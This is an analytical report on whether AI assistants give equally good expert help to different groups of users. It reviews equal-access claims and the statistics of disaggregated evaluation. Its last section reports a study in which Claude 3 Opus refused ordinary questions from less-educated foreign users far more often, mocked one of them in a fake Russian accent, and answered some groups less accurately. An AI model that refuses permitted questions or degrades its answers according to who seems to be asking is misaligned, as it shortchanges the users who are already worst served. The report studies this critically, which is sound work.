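# Does AI Equalize Access to Expertise? Checking the Claims Against Measured Performance for Different Groups of Users

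## What is claimed about equal access, and what each claim would have to show

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are products built on large language models that people consult in conversation. People ask them questions they would once have taken to a doctor, a lawyer or a tutor, if they had one. The companies that make assistants, and many governments, say that AI will therefore widen access to expert help or make it more equal. This report calls such statements equal-access claims. They are hard to check because "access" can mean that more people are able to ask, that everyone gets equally good answers, or that the gap narrows between people who were badly served before and everyone else.

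OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026), a report on how Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare, makes a claim about equal access in a chapter titled "Closing access gaps." Its main evidence is a count of messages from "hospital deserts," which OpenAI defines as places more than thirty minutes' drive from a general medical or children's hospital. In four weeks of anonymized data from late 2025, users in these places sent ChatGPT an average of more than 580,000 health-related messages a week. OpenAI also reports that seven in ten U.S. health conversations with ChatGPT happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m.

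Rural areas do have a real need for care. Since 2010 about ten rural hospitals a year have closed or given up their inpatient beds, and the advisory firm Chartis, whose figures OpenAI cites, considers more than 400 others vulnerable to closure. But OpenAI's numbers on messages are less solid. If a clinic is open nine hours a day, 62.5% of messages spread evenly around the clock would fall outside its hours, and more if weekends count as out of hours. OpenAI's state-by-state counts of desert messages for "a sample month" add up to about 555,000, fewer than it reports for a single week, and it does not explain the difference. Wyoming supposedly leads the country with 4.15% of all desert messages, yet its 3,308 messages are 0.6% of that month's total. The percentage is probably the share of Wyoming's own health messages that came from deserts.

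OpenAI's report gives no accuracy figures for the answers people receive, either in hospital deserts or anywhere else. With that evidence, the problems described above would matter little. OpenAI says answers are more reliable when they draw on a patient's own documents, but not how reliable they are otherwise. The chapter's only story from a rural town is about a family physician in Miles City, Montana, who uses software based on OpenAI's models to draft her visit notes. The company concedes that AI "will not, on its own, reopen a shuttered hospital," and describes the contribution more modestly as helping people interpret information and prepare for care.

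To show whether people in hospital deserts get good answers, OpenAI would have to grade the answers they get and publish the results separately from everyone else's. These users are a subgroup, a set of users who share a trait such as location, language, dialect, age or level of schooling. Reporting a system's performance for each subgroup, instead of as one average, is called disaggregated evaluation. It is the right evidence for only some of the things people mean when they say that an assistant serves everyone.

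### Five claims that travel under one name

Someone who says that AI equalizes access to expertise may be asserting any of the following.

1. The assistant is available to everyone.
2. People in every group use it.
3. Its answers are equally good for every group.
4. Every group is better off for having it.
5. The gap between well-served and badly served groups gets smaller.

Availability is the easiest claim to establish. The evidence is the product's price, the countries and languages it is available in, the devices it runs on, and the minimum age for using it. Network coverage is also evidence, because someone without a usable internet connection can't use even a free product.

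A claim about use has to show what share of a subgroup's members use AI. OpenAI's 580,000 messages a week could come from 580,000 people who each wrote once or from 83,000 who wrote every day. Without a comparable rate for people who live near hospitals, nobody can tell from the figure whether rural Americans use ChatGPT more or less than others do.

To show equal quality, a tester has to give the assistant comparable questions from different subgroups, grade the answers by one standard and publish the scores side by side. The difference between two subgroups' scores is the performance gap. A high average score doesn't rule out a large gap. For example, if one subgroup asks one in twenty of the questions, and the assistant gets 80% of those right and makes no mistakes with anyone else, it is still right 99% of the time overall.

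Benefit is how much better a person does with the assistant than with whatever they would otherwise have used. The best evidence is an experiment in which some people get the assistant, others carry on as before, and researchers follow both groups to an outcome that matters, such as recovery from an illness or a correctly filed claim. Better answers do not guarantee better outcomes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* described two studies that illustrate this. In Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, researchers found fewer documented errors when clinicians had an AI tool. In a later trial of a separate system, AI Consult 2.0, researchers found no significant change in treatment failure after fourteen days. The users in both studies were clinicians, who are presumably better able to act on good advice than a patient alone at home.

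To show that an AI assistant narrows a gap, a study has to measure outcomes for at least two groups, with and without the assistant. The gap can grow even if everyone benefits, as it would if an AI tutor raised poor children's marks by five points and rich children's by ten.

Most public statements are not explicit about which of these claims they make. Several from 2025 and 2026 are specific enough to sort, and sorting them shows where evidence is lacking.

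### ChatGPT's health features

On July 23, 2026, OpenAI opened the health features of ChatGPT to adults across the United States. Users can connect medical records and Apple Health data, which the assistant can then use in conversation. More than 300 million people a week were already asking it about their health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The launch is good evidence for a claim of availability, because logged-in users aged 18 and over could get the features on the web and on iPhones, on free and paid plans. In practice, though, a patient's records help only if they are held by a hospital system that OpenAI supports, and data from wearables have to pass through Apple Health.

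Free and paying users got different models, so equal access did not mean equal quality. Free users got GPT-5.5 Instant, which had matched OpenAI's best reasoning models of the time on the company's hardest health evaluations. Paying users got GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called its strongest model yet for health and recommended for more complex questions. By OpenAI's own account, paying users got better answers, but the company did not say how much better they were for the kinds of questions ordinary users ask.

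Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president of health product, made the boldest claim at the press briefing, saying that the company's models could now reason at levels "better than clinician level." When reporters asked for more, Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health work, said he would "temper" that, though individual studies pointed in that direction. The Verge first reported the exchange, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants your medical records* repeated it, commenting that the claim had not held up under the first follow-up question.

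That may be a little unfair to Alexander, since Singhal did not fully withdraw the claim. But even if the claim were true without qualification, it would compare how well a model and clinicians reason on average. A farmer who describes chest pain in a few misspelled words needs the model to reason well about that message, and a comparison with clinicians on other material doesn't show whether it does. This leaves open whether consumer law would require evidence for such a remark.

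At the same briefing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, Alexander said the latest GPT-5 models correctly send people to emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should, and avoid doing so unnecessarily 99% of the time. These figures come from OpenAI's own evaluations, in which physicians write scenarios and detailed grading rules. Rebecca Soskin Hicks, a pediatrician who works with OpenAI, said the tests have to include ambiguous and underspecified situations. Alexander did not break the figures down by user group. OpenAI's launch post also gave no breakdown when it reported that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, its test of difficult health tasks.

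OpenAI's executives also said that ChatGPT is not for diagnosis or treatment, that it supports medical care rather than replacing it, and that it can still make mistakes. These warnings seem at odds with the claim that it reasons better than clinicians. The executives also addressed them to all users alike, without saying whether ChatGPT is wrong more often for some people than for others.

### Claude across languages

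Anthropic, the company behind the assistant Claude, has made a claim specifically about equal quality. In October 2025 it told software developers in its documentation that Claude kept up "consistent relative performance" in both widely spoken languages and lower-resource ones, which have little digital text to learn from. As evidence, it listed just below the claim each model's scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, as a percentage of that model's English score. Claude Opus 4 reached 98.0% in Spanish and 78.9% in Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria. The small Haiku 3.5 reached 94.6% in Spanish and 46.1% in Yoruba.

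The performance in that table is hard to call consistent. Yet the claim that it is consistent was still in Anthropic's *Multilingual support* in July 2026, above a newer table that listed Opus 4.1 at 80.3% in Yoruba, Sonnet 4.5 at 79.7% and Haiku 4.5 at 52.7%. Further down the page, Anthropic acknowledged that performance varies by language and is strongest in widely spoken ones.

By late November 2026 the sentence was gone and the results had improved a great deal. Anthropic now reports that Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest model in the table, achieves 98.5% of its English score in Yoruba. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, achieves about 98% of its English score in Spanish but only 87.0% in Yoruba. The new scores come from a different version of the exam, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but scores within the table can be compared with each other. The claim of equal quality is now nearly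 true for the best model, at least on exam questions, but not for the smallest. A charity or health ministry building a free service on a tight budget has good reason to choose the smaller model, and its users may well speak Yoruba.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing results by subgroup next to its claim, which the other claimants have not done. Anyone could see from those results that the claim was too strong.

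### What governments promised in New Delhi

To "democratize" a technology usually means to put it within reach of more people. Governments used the word often at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, though more about countries than about individual users. Ninety countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development endorsed the New Delhi Declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). They agreed that AI "holds the potential to uplift all sections of society" by giving individuals access to knowledge, services and opportunities. The wording suggests a benefit for every group, but only a potential one, and the declaration contains no measure of the quality of the answers people get.

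The endorsers also took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, describing it as a voluntary and non-binding framework for access to "foundational AI resources." *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg, 2026) makes the Charter's subject clearer. It is a conversation between Nidhi Singh, a researcher at Carnegie India, and Saurabh Garg, the Indian official who chaired the working group behind the Charter. More than 30 countries took part in the group, which asked how countries with very little computing power or data, and very few models or skilled people, could get more. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* (2025) had already defined India's goal in similar terms: making infrastructure available and affordable to a wide set of users.

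So the Charter belongs under availability, mostly of the means of building AI. This could matter a great deal for quality later, because a country with its own data and computing power can train models in languages that foreign companies neglect. But the connection is indirect, and poorer citizens could still get worse answers than richer ones even if their government met every aim of the Charter.

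Paraphrases of such documents tend to overstate them. The Declaration's preamble describes the benefits of AI with the phrase "shared by humanity," while the state broadcaster's summary, News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), uses "equitably shared across humanity," which is much closer to a promise about gaps between groups. At the summit, AI companies also made voluntary commitments, which Tech Policy Press' *What the India AI Summit Leaders Declaration Means for the Future* interprets as aimed mainly at wider deployment.

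### Tutors and lawyers

In January 2026 the British government announced AI tutoring tools that could reach up to 450,000 disadvantaged children, "levelling the playing field" for families who cannot pay for private tutors and "helping to close the attainment gap." According to the UK government's *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, one in four disadvantaged pupils gets at least a grade 5 in both English and mathematics at GCSE, compared with more than half of their peers. Pupils in England take these exams at about sixteen.

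This claim is about a narrower gap, and it is unusually testable because exam results come out every year. It is also a forecast, since the tools are due in schools by the end of 2027 and by mid-2026 the Department for Education (2026) had got only as far as selecting eight developers to design them. Whittaker, in *Ministers to trial AI tutoring in England’s schools*, accurately called the scheme a trial.

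The figure of 450,000 is an estimate of how many children the tools might reach, so it again measures availability. For the effect on learning, the UK government's *EdTech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* cites evidence on tutoring in general, which is that private tutoring can speed up learning by as much as five months. Nobody yet knows how much of that gain software can reproduce, or for which pupils. The invitation usefully requires every bidder to show how its product will benefit disadvantaged pupils in particular, though at the bidding stage this can only be a plan. If the department later asks for results for both disadvantaged and better-off pupils, it will be able to judge its own claim. It needs both because children from richer homes may also use the tools and may get more out of them.

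In law, the promises are vaguer. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Chatbots* describes public-facing assistants that "could improve access to justice" by helping people understand their rights or settle common problems without an adviser. The tentative wording is appropriate because the project is in what the ministry calls its scanning phase. Sarah Rapson, chief executive of the Solicitors Regulation Authority for England and Wales, went further in June 2026, saying that AI tools "are improving access to justice in a practical and meaningful way" (Law Gazette, reposted by Practice Source). Her examples were small businesses recovering debts and consumers finding their way through legal processes.

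There is decent evidence that people use these tools. *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI*, published by the law reform charity JUSTICE, reports that one in six people with a legal problem turns to AI for advice and suggests that some groups do so more than others. It is harder to show that the tools improve access to justice. County courts and many tribunals are receiving more claims, and people who work in the system worry that claims drafted with AI are adding to the strain, although Jed Meers of the Administrative Fairness Lab points out that rising demand has many causes. An assistant that helps one person file a claim may make others wait longer. Rapson is probably already right if "access to justice" means filing a claim, but if it means getting what the law entitles you to, somebody would have to follow the cases to their end to find out.

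### When the alternative is no expert at all

Proponents of the equal-access claims have a serious argument that does not depend on equal quality, although they can seem to have mostly proved the easy claims and only implied the hard ones.

Alexander made a version of this claim at the July briefing, when a reporter asked about a lawsuit. She said that hundreds of millions of people already go to the internet for health information and that "not everyone has equal access to quality care." If so, comparing an assistant with a good doctor is the wrong test for a person who has no good doctor. The average American appointment lasts less than fifteen minutes, by her account, and appointments are usually unavailable at two in the morning. Private tutoring in Britain costs hundreds or thousands of pounds a year. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* examined conversations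 in which people told chatbots that they felt "lost and powerless." A mediocre answer may be very valuable to someone in that position. Holding back an assistant until it is as good as a professional, or equally good for everyone, protects only people who already have access to professionals.

Differences in outcome could shrink even if AI gives some people better answers than others. A person who had no help and now gets a passable answer may gain more than a person who already had an excellent doctor and now gets an excellent answer. So a performance gap does not by itself refute the claim that AI narrows differences in outcome.

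How widely the argument applies depends on what people would have done without an AI assistant, and they would rarely have done nothing. They might have searched the web, as Alexander herself said, or asked a relative, or driven the forty minutes. OpenAI defines hospital deserts by distance from a hospital, so some of them may have a clinic. In the lawsuit, a man in Florida alleges that ChatGPT's recommendations led him to put off treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can kill. If he is right, he had care within reach and delayed getting it because of ChatGPT. OpenAI tells of a woman in San Francisco who used ChatGPT to recognize her mother's emergency in Indonesia. Neither case shows how often ChatGPT delays care or gets an emergency right, which would require counting both kinds of outcome.

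Mistakes also do more harm when no expert is there to catch them. OpenAI advises users to verify important information and to discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider. That advice is sensible for patients who have a doctor, because the doctor may correct a wrong answer before it does harm. But the argument for equal access is strongest for patients who have no doctor to ask. An error rate that is tolerable for the average user may be too high for them, which is a reason to measure it separately for this group.

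## How performance is measured for each group

Poor choices in designing a test can hide a real gap between an assistant's scores for two groups or produce a false one. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) goes through those choices in order. Most of the team worked at Microsoft, and most of their examples come from face recognition, but anyone testing an assistant faces nearly all the same decisions.

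### What to compare

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an assistant answers health questions as well for people who left school at sixteen as for university graduates. If the tester is only looking for possible problems, Barocas and colleagues call the evaluation exploratory. A confirmatory evaluation is meant to give a definite answer, so the tester has to state a hypothesis in advance and account for everything else that could affect the scores, such as age. This is so hard that Barocas and colleagues consider most of the well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory. An exploratory result is a good reason to run another test, but it isn't enough to conclude that a company's assistant does or doesn't serve one group worse than another.

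When choosing questions, the tester could hold other factors constant, for example by using only correctly spelled ones. Any remaining gap would then be easier to attribute to schooling. But if the assistant makes errors mainly on misspelled questions, and early school leavers misspell more, the test would miss the problem. Similarly, poor lighting lowers face detection performance more for people with darker skin, so a test in good light understates the gap. Testing a range of spellings is safer, though it takes more questions.

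The tester also has to pick a measure. An assistant that advises people whether to seek urgent care can send healthy people to hospital or keep sick people at home. A group can have few errors of one kind and many of the other, so the tester needs to report both error rates.

### The gap and the benefit

The performance gap and the benefit are both subtractions:

- performance gap = group A's result − group B's result
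- benefit = result with the assistant − result without it

If B is the worse-off group, it follows that

- gap with the assistant = gap without it − (B's benefit − A's benefit).

The gap between group A and a lower-scoring group B shrinks only if B benefits more from the assistant than A does. Suppose 70% of group A solve a problem correctly on their own and 85% do with the assistant, a benefit of 15 points. If group B rises from 40% to 60%, its benefit is 20 points and the gap falls from 30 points to 25. If B rises only to 50%, the gap grows to 35.

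B's success rate rises to 60% with the assistant, but its risk of failure relative to A's also rises. On their own, B's members failed twice as often as A's (60% against 30%). With the assistant, they fail 2.7 times as often (40% against 15%). A company could still truthfully announce that the gap had narrowed, because the difference fell from 30 percentage points to 25. Barocas and colleagues point out that relative figures can make a disparity easier to grasp, but here the relative and absolute figures move in opposite directions, so the only safe course is to publish all four percentages.

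### Finding out who is asking

To sort results by group, the tester has to know who is asking or simulate a user from each group. In a controlled test, the tester keeps the question fixed and changes only the signs of who is asking. The first three methods below usually work this way.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Stated biography | Whether the assistant answers the same question differently after reading a description of the user | How often this happens in ordinary use, where few people introduce themselves so fully |
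| Name | Whether the assistant reacts to a name it might see in someone's account | Which trait it reacts to, because a name can suggest sex, ethnicity and class at once |
| Writing style or dialect | Whether wording common in a group leads to worse answers | Whether the assistant has identified the group or simply handles the wording badly |
| Language | How good the answers are in each language | How people fare who write in a second language; bad translations can also lower the scores |
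| Recruited people | How real members of a group manage a set task | How people who didn't take part would manage, or how anyone handles a problem of their own |
| Live traffic, sorted by location or inferred traits | How the assistant performs in ordinary use | Why the results differ, because groups ask different things and the sorting contains errors |

Controlled tests change only the signal of a user's group, so they are the best way to establish that the signal causes a difference. But different signals for the same group can give different results. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on requests for advice about health, salaries and the law. It signalled race through names, African American English, earlier conversations and outright statements.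 For each model and type of advice, it identified which racial group came out ahead under most of the signals. A test using just one signal gave the opposite result in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

The result most signals agree on isn't necessarily right. When the signal was a name or an earlier conversation, the differences were often so close to zero that their direction means little. Still, in eight of the nine combinations of model and advice, at least two signals gave clearly opposite results for race.

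One reason is that models often don't infer race from dialect. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess users' race, it identified 99.3% of Black users if the prompt stated their race, but 9.7% if dialect was the only clue. OLMo 2, a smaller open model, never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers changed in response to dialect more than those of either of the other two models.

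The choice of signal mattered even more in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found significant differences between groups in one of 24 comparisons when they put a name in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model. They found them in 20 when the simulated user stated an identity outright, and in nine when they used real earlier conversations, probably the most natural signal of the three. A tester could nearly get a desired result by choosing the signal, so a credible test should use several and report each one separately.

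Signals of group membership also carry other information. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Chilean name María Quispe, which suggests both ethnicity and social status. A test based on names, the method OpenAI chose for its own study, therefore measures the reaction to everything a name suggests. Some of the information in a signal may be useful, since a user who mentions being a vice president at a consulting firm may reasonably want different career advice.

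Another limit is that most simulated users ask in identical words. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) notes that real users may phrase its questions differently. Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *StabilityBench*, get a little closer to ordinary use. Their simulated users reveal details such as first language, schooling or insurance status over several turns, then ask an unchanged test question. The researchers count answers that change from right to wrong and from wrong to right, because the average can stay the same while the errors move to different questions.

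Studies that recruit real people capture their own wording, misunderstandings and impatience. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria completed online shopping tasks with an AI agent. The study was partly a test of whether simulated users are a fair substitute for real ones, and it found that they were not. American participants reported their own race and dialect, so the researchers did not have to guess. But most groups had only about 40 members, and the smallest had 22. Recruitment can also exclude the people a study most needs. Barocas and colleagues cite a project in which many people with disabilities could not record and upload the required video or speech samples.

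### When nobody knows the user's group

Live traffic includes far more people, but a developer's logs may not record their education, ethnicity or disability. The developer can ask users for this information, but some will refuse. Suppose 60% of the early school leavers who use an assistant say that they left school early, and it answers 80% of those users' questions correctly. The score for the whole group could be anywhere from 48%, if the other 40% got only wrong answers, to 88%, if they got only right ones. Neither extreme is likely, but people who distrust the form may well differ from people who fill it in, and collecting more responses from people who are willing to answer won't show how.

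The other remedy is to infer each user's group, which works badly for small groups. If a program correctly identifies 90% of the members of a group that makes up 2% of users, and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, only 27% of the flagged users belong to the group, because non-members far outnumber members. A true gap of 10 points would then be measured as less than 3, assuming the program's errors are unrelated to the quality of the answers. If the program identifies only members who write in a strong dialect, and the assistant handles that dialect worst, the measured gap could instead be larger than the true one.

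Real programs may do much worse than this imaginary one. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a frontier model, to infer seven traits of users from real conversations. The model did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of the traits, gender and English proficiency.

Microsoft's search engine Bing had better data, because users gave their age and gender when they registered. *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) also predicted both traits from each person's searches and discarded anyone whose prediction didn't match what they had registered. This presumably removed many false entries, but it also removed honest users whose searches were unusual for their age or gender, and a search engine might serve those people worst.

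Location is easier to record, but it reveals little about an individual, since some rich people live in poor districts. Inferring traits at all also raises an ethical objection. Barocas and colleagues warn that it imposes labels on people, who may not want the evaluation to happen, and that a dataset recording who belongs to which group can itself do harm.

### Marking the answers

A program can grade questions that have one known answer. Open-ended advice needs a judge, and testers often use another language model because experts are expensive.

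If this automatic grader makes the same mistakes at the same rate for both groups, the measured gap will be too small but in the right direction. If its error rates differ between the groups, it can create a false gap. Suppose the assistant is right 80% of the time for both groups, and the grader never passes a wrong answer. If it accepts 95% of the right answers given to group A but only 90% of those given to group B, the scores will be 76% and 72%, a gap of 4 points that doesn't exist. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) explains that this bias comes from the difference between the grader's errors for the two groups, so high overall accuracy does not prevent it.

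A larger test does not correct a grader's errors. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), which is about comparing two versions of a product, includes a case in which a true improvement of 2 points appears as a decline of a quarter of a point, because the grader misses slightly more of the new version's successes. Adding questions only makes the wrong result more precise. Graders may also disagree with each other, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) finds that extra questions do not remove that source of error either.

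AI graders are likely to be less reliable in some languages than in others. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews a study in which a version of GPT-4 agreed with human graders much less in Bengali and Odia than in other languages. It still ranked the models much as the humans did, so a grader can be good enough to rank models but not to compare groups of users. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), six models gave lower ratings to non-native writing even when they weren't told who wrote it. Those models were rating people's own texts, but a grader that sees the user's question next to the assistant's answer might also rate the answer lower because the question is in non-native writing.

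The remedy is to have people check a random sample of the grades within each group. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) describes the standard correction, which adds the grader's average error in the checked sample to its average score. In the example above, the checkers would find that the grader was 4 points too harsh on answers to group A and 8 points too harsh on answers to group B. The correction would bring both groups back to 80%, give or take sampling error.

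The sample of conversations must be random. Companies often review conversations because a user complained or a filter flagged them, and people in some groups may complain more readily than others. Kawano and colleagues tested this kind of selection on conversations that users had rated, and sampled rejected responses about twice as often as the others. The estimates were biased, and the bias remained as the sample grew.

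### How many people a test needs

With few users, a gap can appear or disappear by luck. A tester should therefore work out the necessary numbers beforehand, as *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends. Two conventions go into the calculation. A significance level of 5% means that if no gap exists, the test will wrongly report one 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that if the gap is as large as the tester supposes, the test will detect it 80% of the time. To tell 80% accuracy from 75%, with one graded answer per user, each group needs

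(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ (0.80 − 0.75)² ≈ 1,090 users.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the two conventions. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so detecting a small gap takes many more users. Telling 80% from 70% takes about 290 users per group, and telling 80% from 78% takes about 6,500.

If a group makes up 2% of traffic, a random sample needs about 54,500 users to include 1,090 of its members. If the tester compares the group with all the other users in the sample, about 600 members are enough, but finding them still means sampling about 30,000 people. Sampling the group directly would take far fewer people, but the tester must already know who belongs to it, which is another problem when demographic data is missing.

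Testing whether AI narrows a gap takes even more people, because it involves four scores. In the earlier example, B gained 20 points and A gained 15. Establishing that 5-point difference would take about 2,570 people in each of four groups (A and B, with and without the assistant), or more than 10,000 in all.

Small tests are especially misleading when a company uses them to claim equal quality across groups. With 100 users per group and scores of 80% and 75%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −7 to +17 points. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a 15-point gap. To support a claim of equal quality, the whole interval has to lie close to zero.

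Very large tests can find statistically significant gaps between groups even when the gaps are small. Neplenbroek and colleagues found significant differences in the salaries that models recommended to different groups, but the average difference was only about $360 even between the groups furthest apart. By comparison, recommendations following individual conversations differed by up to $20,000. Unlike the word "significant", a confidence interval shows how large a gap is and how uncertain the estimate is.

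Testing more groups produces more false alarms. Suppose an assistant treats everyone alike and a tester makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level. The chance of no false gaps is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance of at least one is 64%. Five comparisons on each of four measures also make 20, so Abeliuk and colleagues advise choosing the measures in advance. The tester can also set a stricter threshold, most simply by dividing the 5% by 20, but this raises the number of users needed per group from 1,090 to about 2,080.

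Dividing users by several traits at once makes both problems worse. Three age bands, two sexes and four levels of schooling give 24 groups and 276 possible pairs to compare. If women are half of the group that makes up 2% of traffic, a random sample has to be twice as large to include 1,090 of them as to include 1,090 members of the whole group. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found in simulations of clinical AI that statistical power fell sharply as groups became more specific, and that the usual confidence intervals were too narrow in very small groups.

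Performance should also be measured for combinations of groups. In the Gender Shades study, which Barocas and colleagues discuss, three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women overall or darker-skinned people overall. Testing skin tone and gender separately would have understated the error rate for darker-skinned women.

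One compromise is to estimate a small group's score partly from other groups' data. Kawano and colleagues take a weighted average of a group's own score and a score predicted from the rest of the data, with less weight on the group's own score if it comes from few answers. This usually makes estimates more accurate across all groups, but it can make them less accurate for a group that really is different. Suppose 50 graded answers put a group at 60%, the prediction is 80%, and groups typically differ from their predictions by 5 points. The combined estimate is about 73%. If the assistant really does get only 60% right for these people, the estimate shows only about 7 points of the 20-point gap between their score and the prediction.

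### When groups ask different things

When accuracy is measured on the questions users actually ask, part of a gap between groups may arise because one group asks harder questions. For example, an assistant might answer 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones correctly, regardless of who asks. If 80% of group A's questions are easy but only 40% of group B's are, its accuracy will be 84% for group A and 72% for group B.

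Mehrotra and colleagues studied 32 million views of Bing's results pages from two weeks in 2016. Older users seemed much more satisfied than younger ones, but they also searched more often for a particular website, which is easy, while younger users made more rare searches. When the researchers compared only identical searches with the same apparent purpose and the same results, older users seemed only slightly more satisfied. This comparison used less than 4% of the data, and those searches were unusually simple. The measure of satisfaction was also suspect, because Bing counted a click as successful if the user stayed on the page for more than 30 seconds, which slow readers will do whether or not they like what they find.

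The topic of an earlier conversation also affects a model's later answers. In experiments by Neplenbroek and colleagues, the topic, such as travel or looking for a job, predicted a model's salary advice much better than the user's age or gender did.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* why a gap in scores between groups doesn't necessarily mean that a model is bad. They studied models that predict yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient will become ill. These predictions are right more often when the outcome is nearly certain than when the chances are even. If one group contains more borderline patients, even the best possible model will be wrong about that group more often. Equal scores don't prove that a model is fair either, because it should score higher on a group with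 easier cases.

Lower accuracy for some groups may be partly unavoidable, because those groups may send more messages that nobody could answer with certainty, such as a vague description of a pain. But many questions have a knowable answer, such as the maximum safe dose of a common painkiller, and a good enough assistant could score 100% on these for everyone.

Pfohl and colleagues separate the two kinds of gap by reweighting the whole population's results to match one group's characteristics, then comparing that figure with the group's actual score. In the example of easy and hard questions, reweighting everyone's results to B's mix gives 72%, exactly B's score, so the mix explains the entire gap. When the researchers tried the method on American census data, differences in people's recorded characteristics accounted for more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups when a model predicted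 income than when it predicted public health insurance.

But reweighting can also hide a real failure. Pfohl and colleagues warn that it may not distinguish cases that are hard for any model from cases that this model handles badly, perhaps because its training data included too few similar people. Suppose an assistant answers eviction questions poorly because its developer neglected the subject. Tenants facing eviction get worse answers than homeowners asking about wills, but once the tester matches the two groups by topic, the gap disappears from the results. A developer that says its assistant serves everyone equally well should therefore have to publish the gap both before and after matching.

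## Tests in English that change only who seems to be asking

Tests in English that change only the signs of who is asking have found large gaps for some models and almost none for others. The largest gaps were in a model that its developer replaced long ago. Tests of newer models differ so much from the older tests that it's hard to tell how much has improved.

### Biographies in front of exam questions

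Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara ran the fullest test of this kind in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), which the AAAI conference on AI published in 2026. They placed a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question and told the model to pick one of the options. As a control, they also asked every question with no biography. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small version of Llama 3, and the main results cover four runs.

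The main experiment had four imaginary users. Sharon Williams is a neuroscientist from Boston, and Anika Patel is an astrophysicist from Mumbai who writes imperfect English. Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'", and Alexei lives in a Russian village where he fishes and repairs old cars.

On TruthfulQA, all three models scored significantly lower than the control for the users with little schooling and for the non-native speakers. On SciQ, Claude did significantly worse for Jimmy and Alexei. Llama 3 did worse for the less-educated non-native speaker, though only at the 10% significance level, and GPT-4's small declines were not significant. The MIT News article *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* nevertheless reported significant drops "across all three models and both datasets." With three models, two sets of questions and four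 biographies, there were 24 comparisons, and about two would be expected to reach the 10% level by chance alone.

Claude refused to answer 10.9% of the questions from less-educated foreign users, against 3.61% in the control. The rate was 3.01% for less-educated Americans and 3.77% for highly educated foreigners, so neither trait had much effect on its own. GPT-4 hardly ever refused anyone, and Llama 3 refused less-educated foreigners about as often as in the control.

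When Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals, they judged 43.74% of Claude's replies to less-educated users condescending, patronizing or mocking, compared with under 1% for highly educated users. When one user asked on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude replied that the question had nothing to do with fishing, cars or life in a Russian village. It answered the same question correctly for everyone else. In another published example, Claude correctly identified a bar graph but answered in a mock Russian accent, adding "Easy way to compare numbers, da?"

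Country of origin mattered much less for educated users. The researchers adapted real biographies of doctoral students, varying the name and country. GPT-4 and Llama 3 performed about equally well for American, Iranian and Chinese users. Claude answered 72.3% of TruthfulQA questions correctly for an Iranian woman, compared with 78.2% for the control, but it scored above 80% for both Chinese users.

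The four users in the main experiment differ in much more than schooling. An additional experiment is therefore more informative, because it used pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and nearly the same wording, differing only in education. These are the percentages of SciQ questions that each model answered correctly:

| Model | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
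|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

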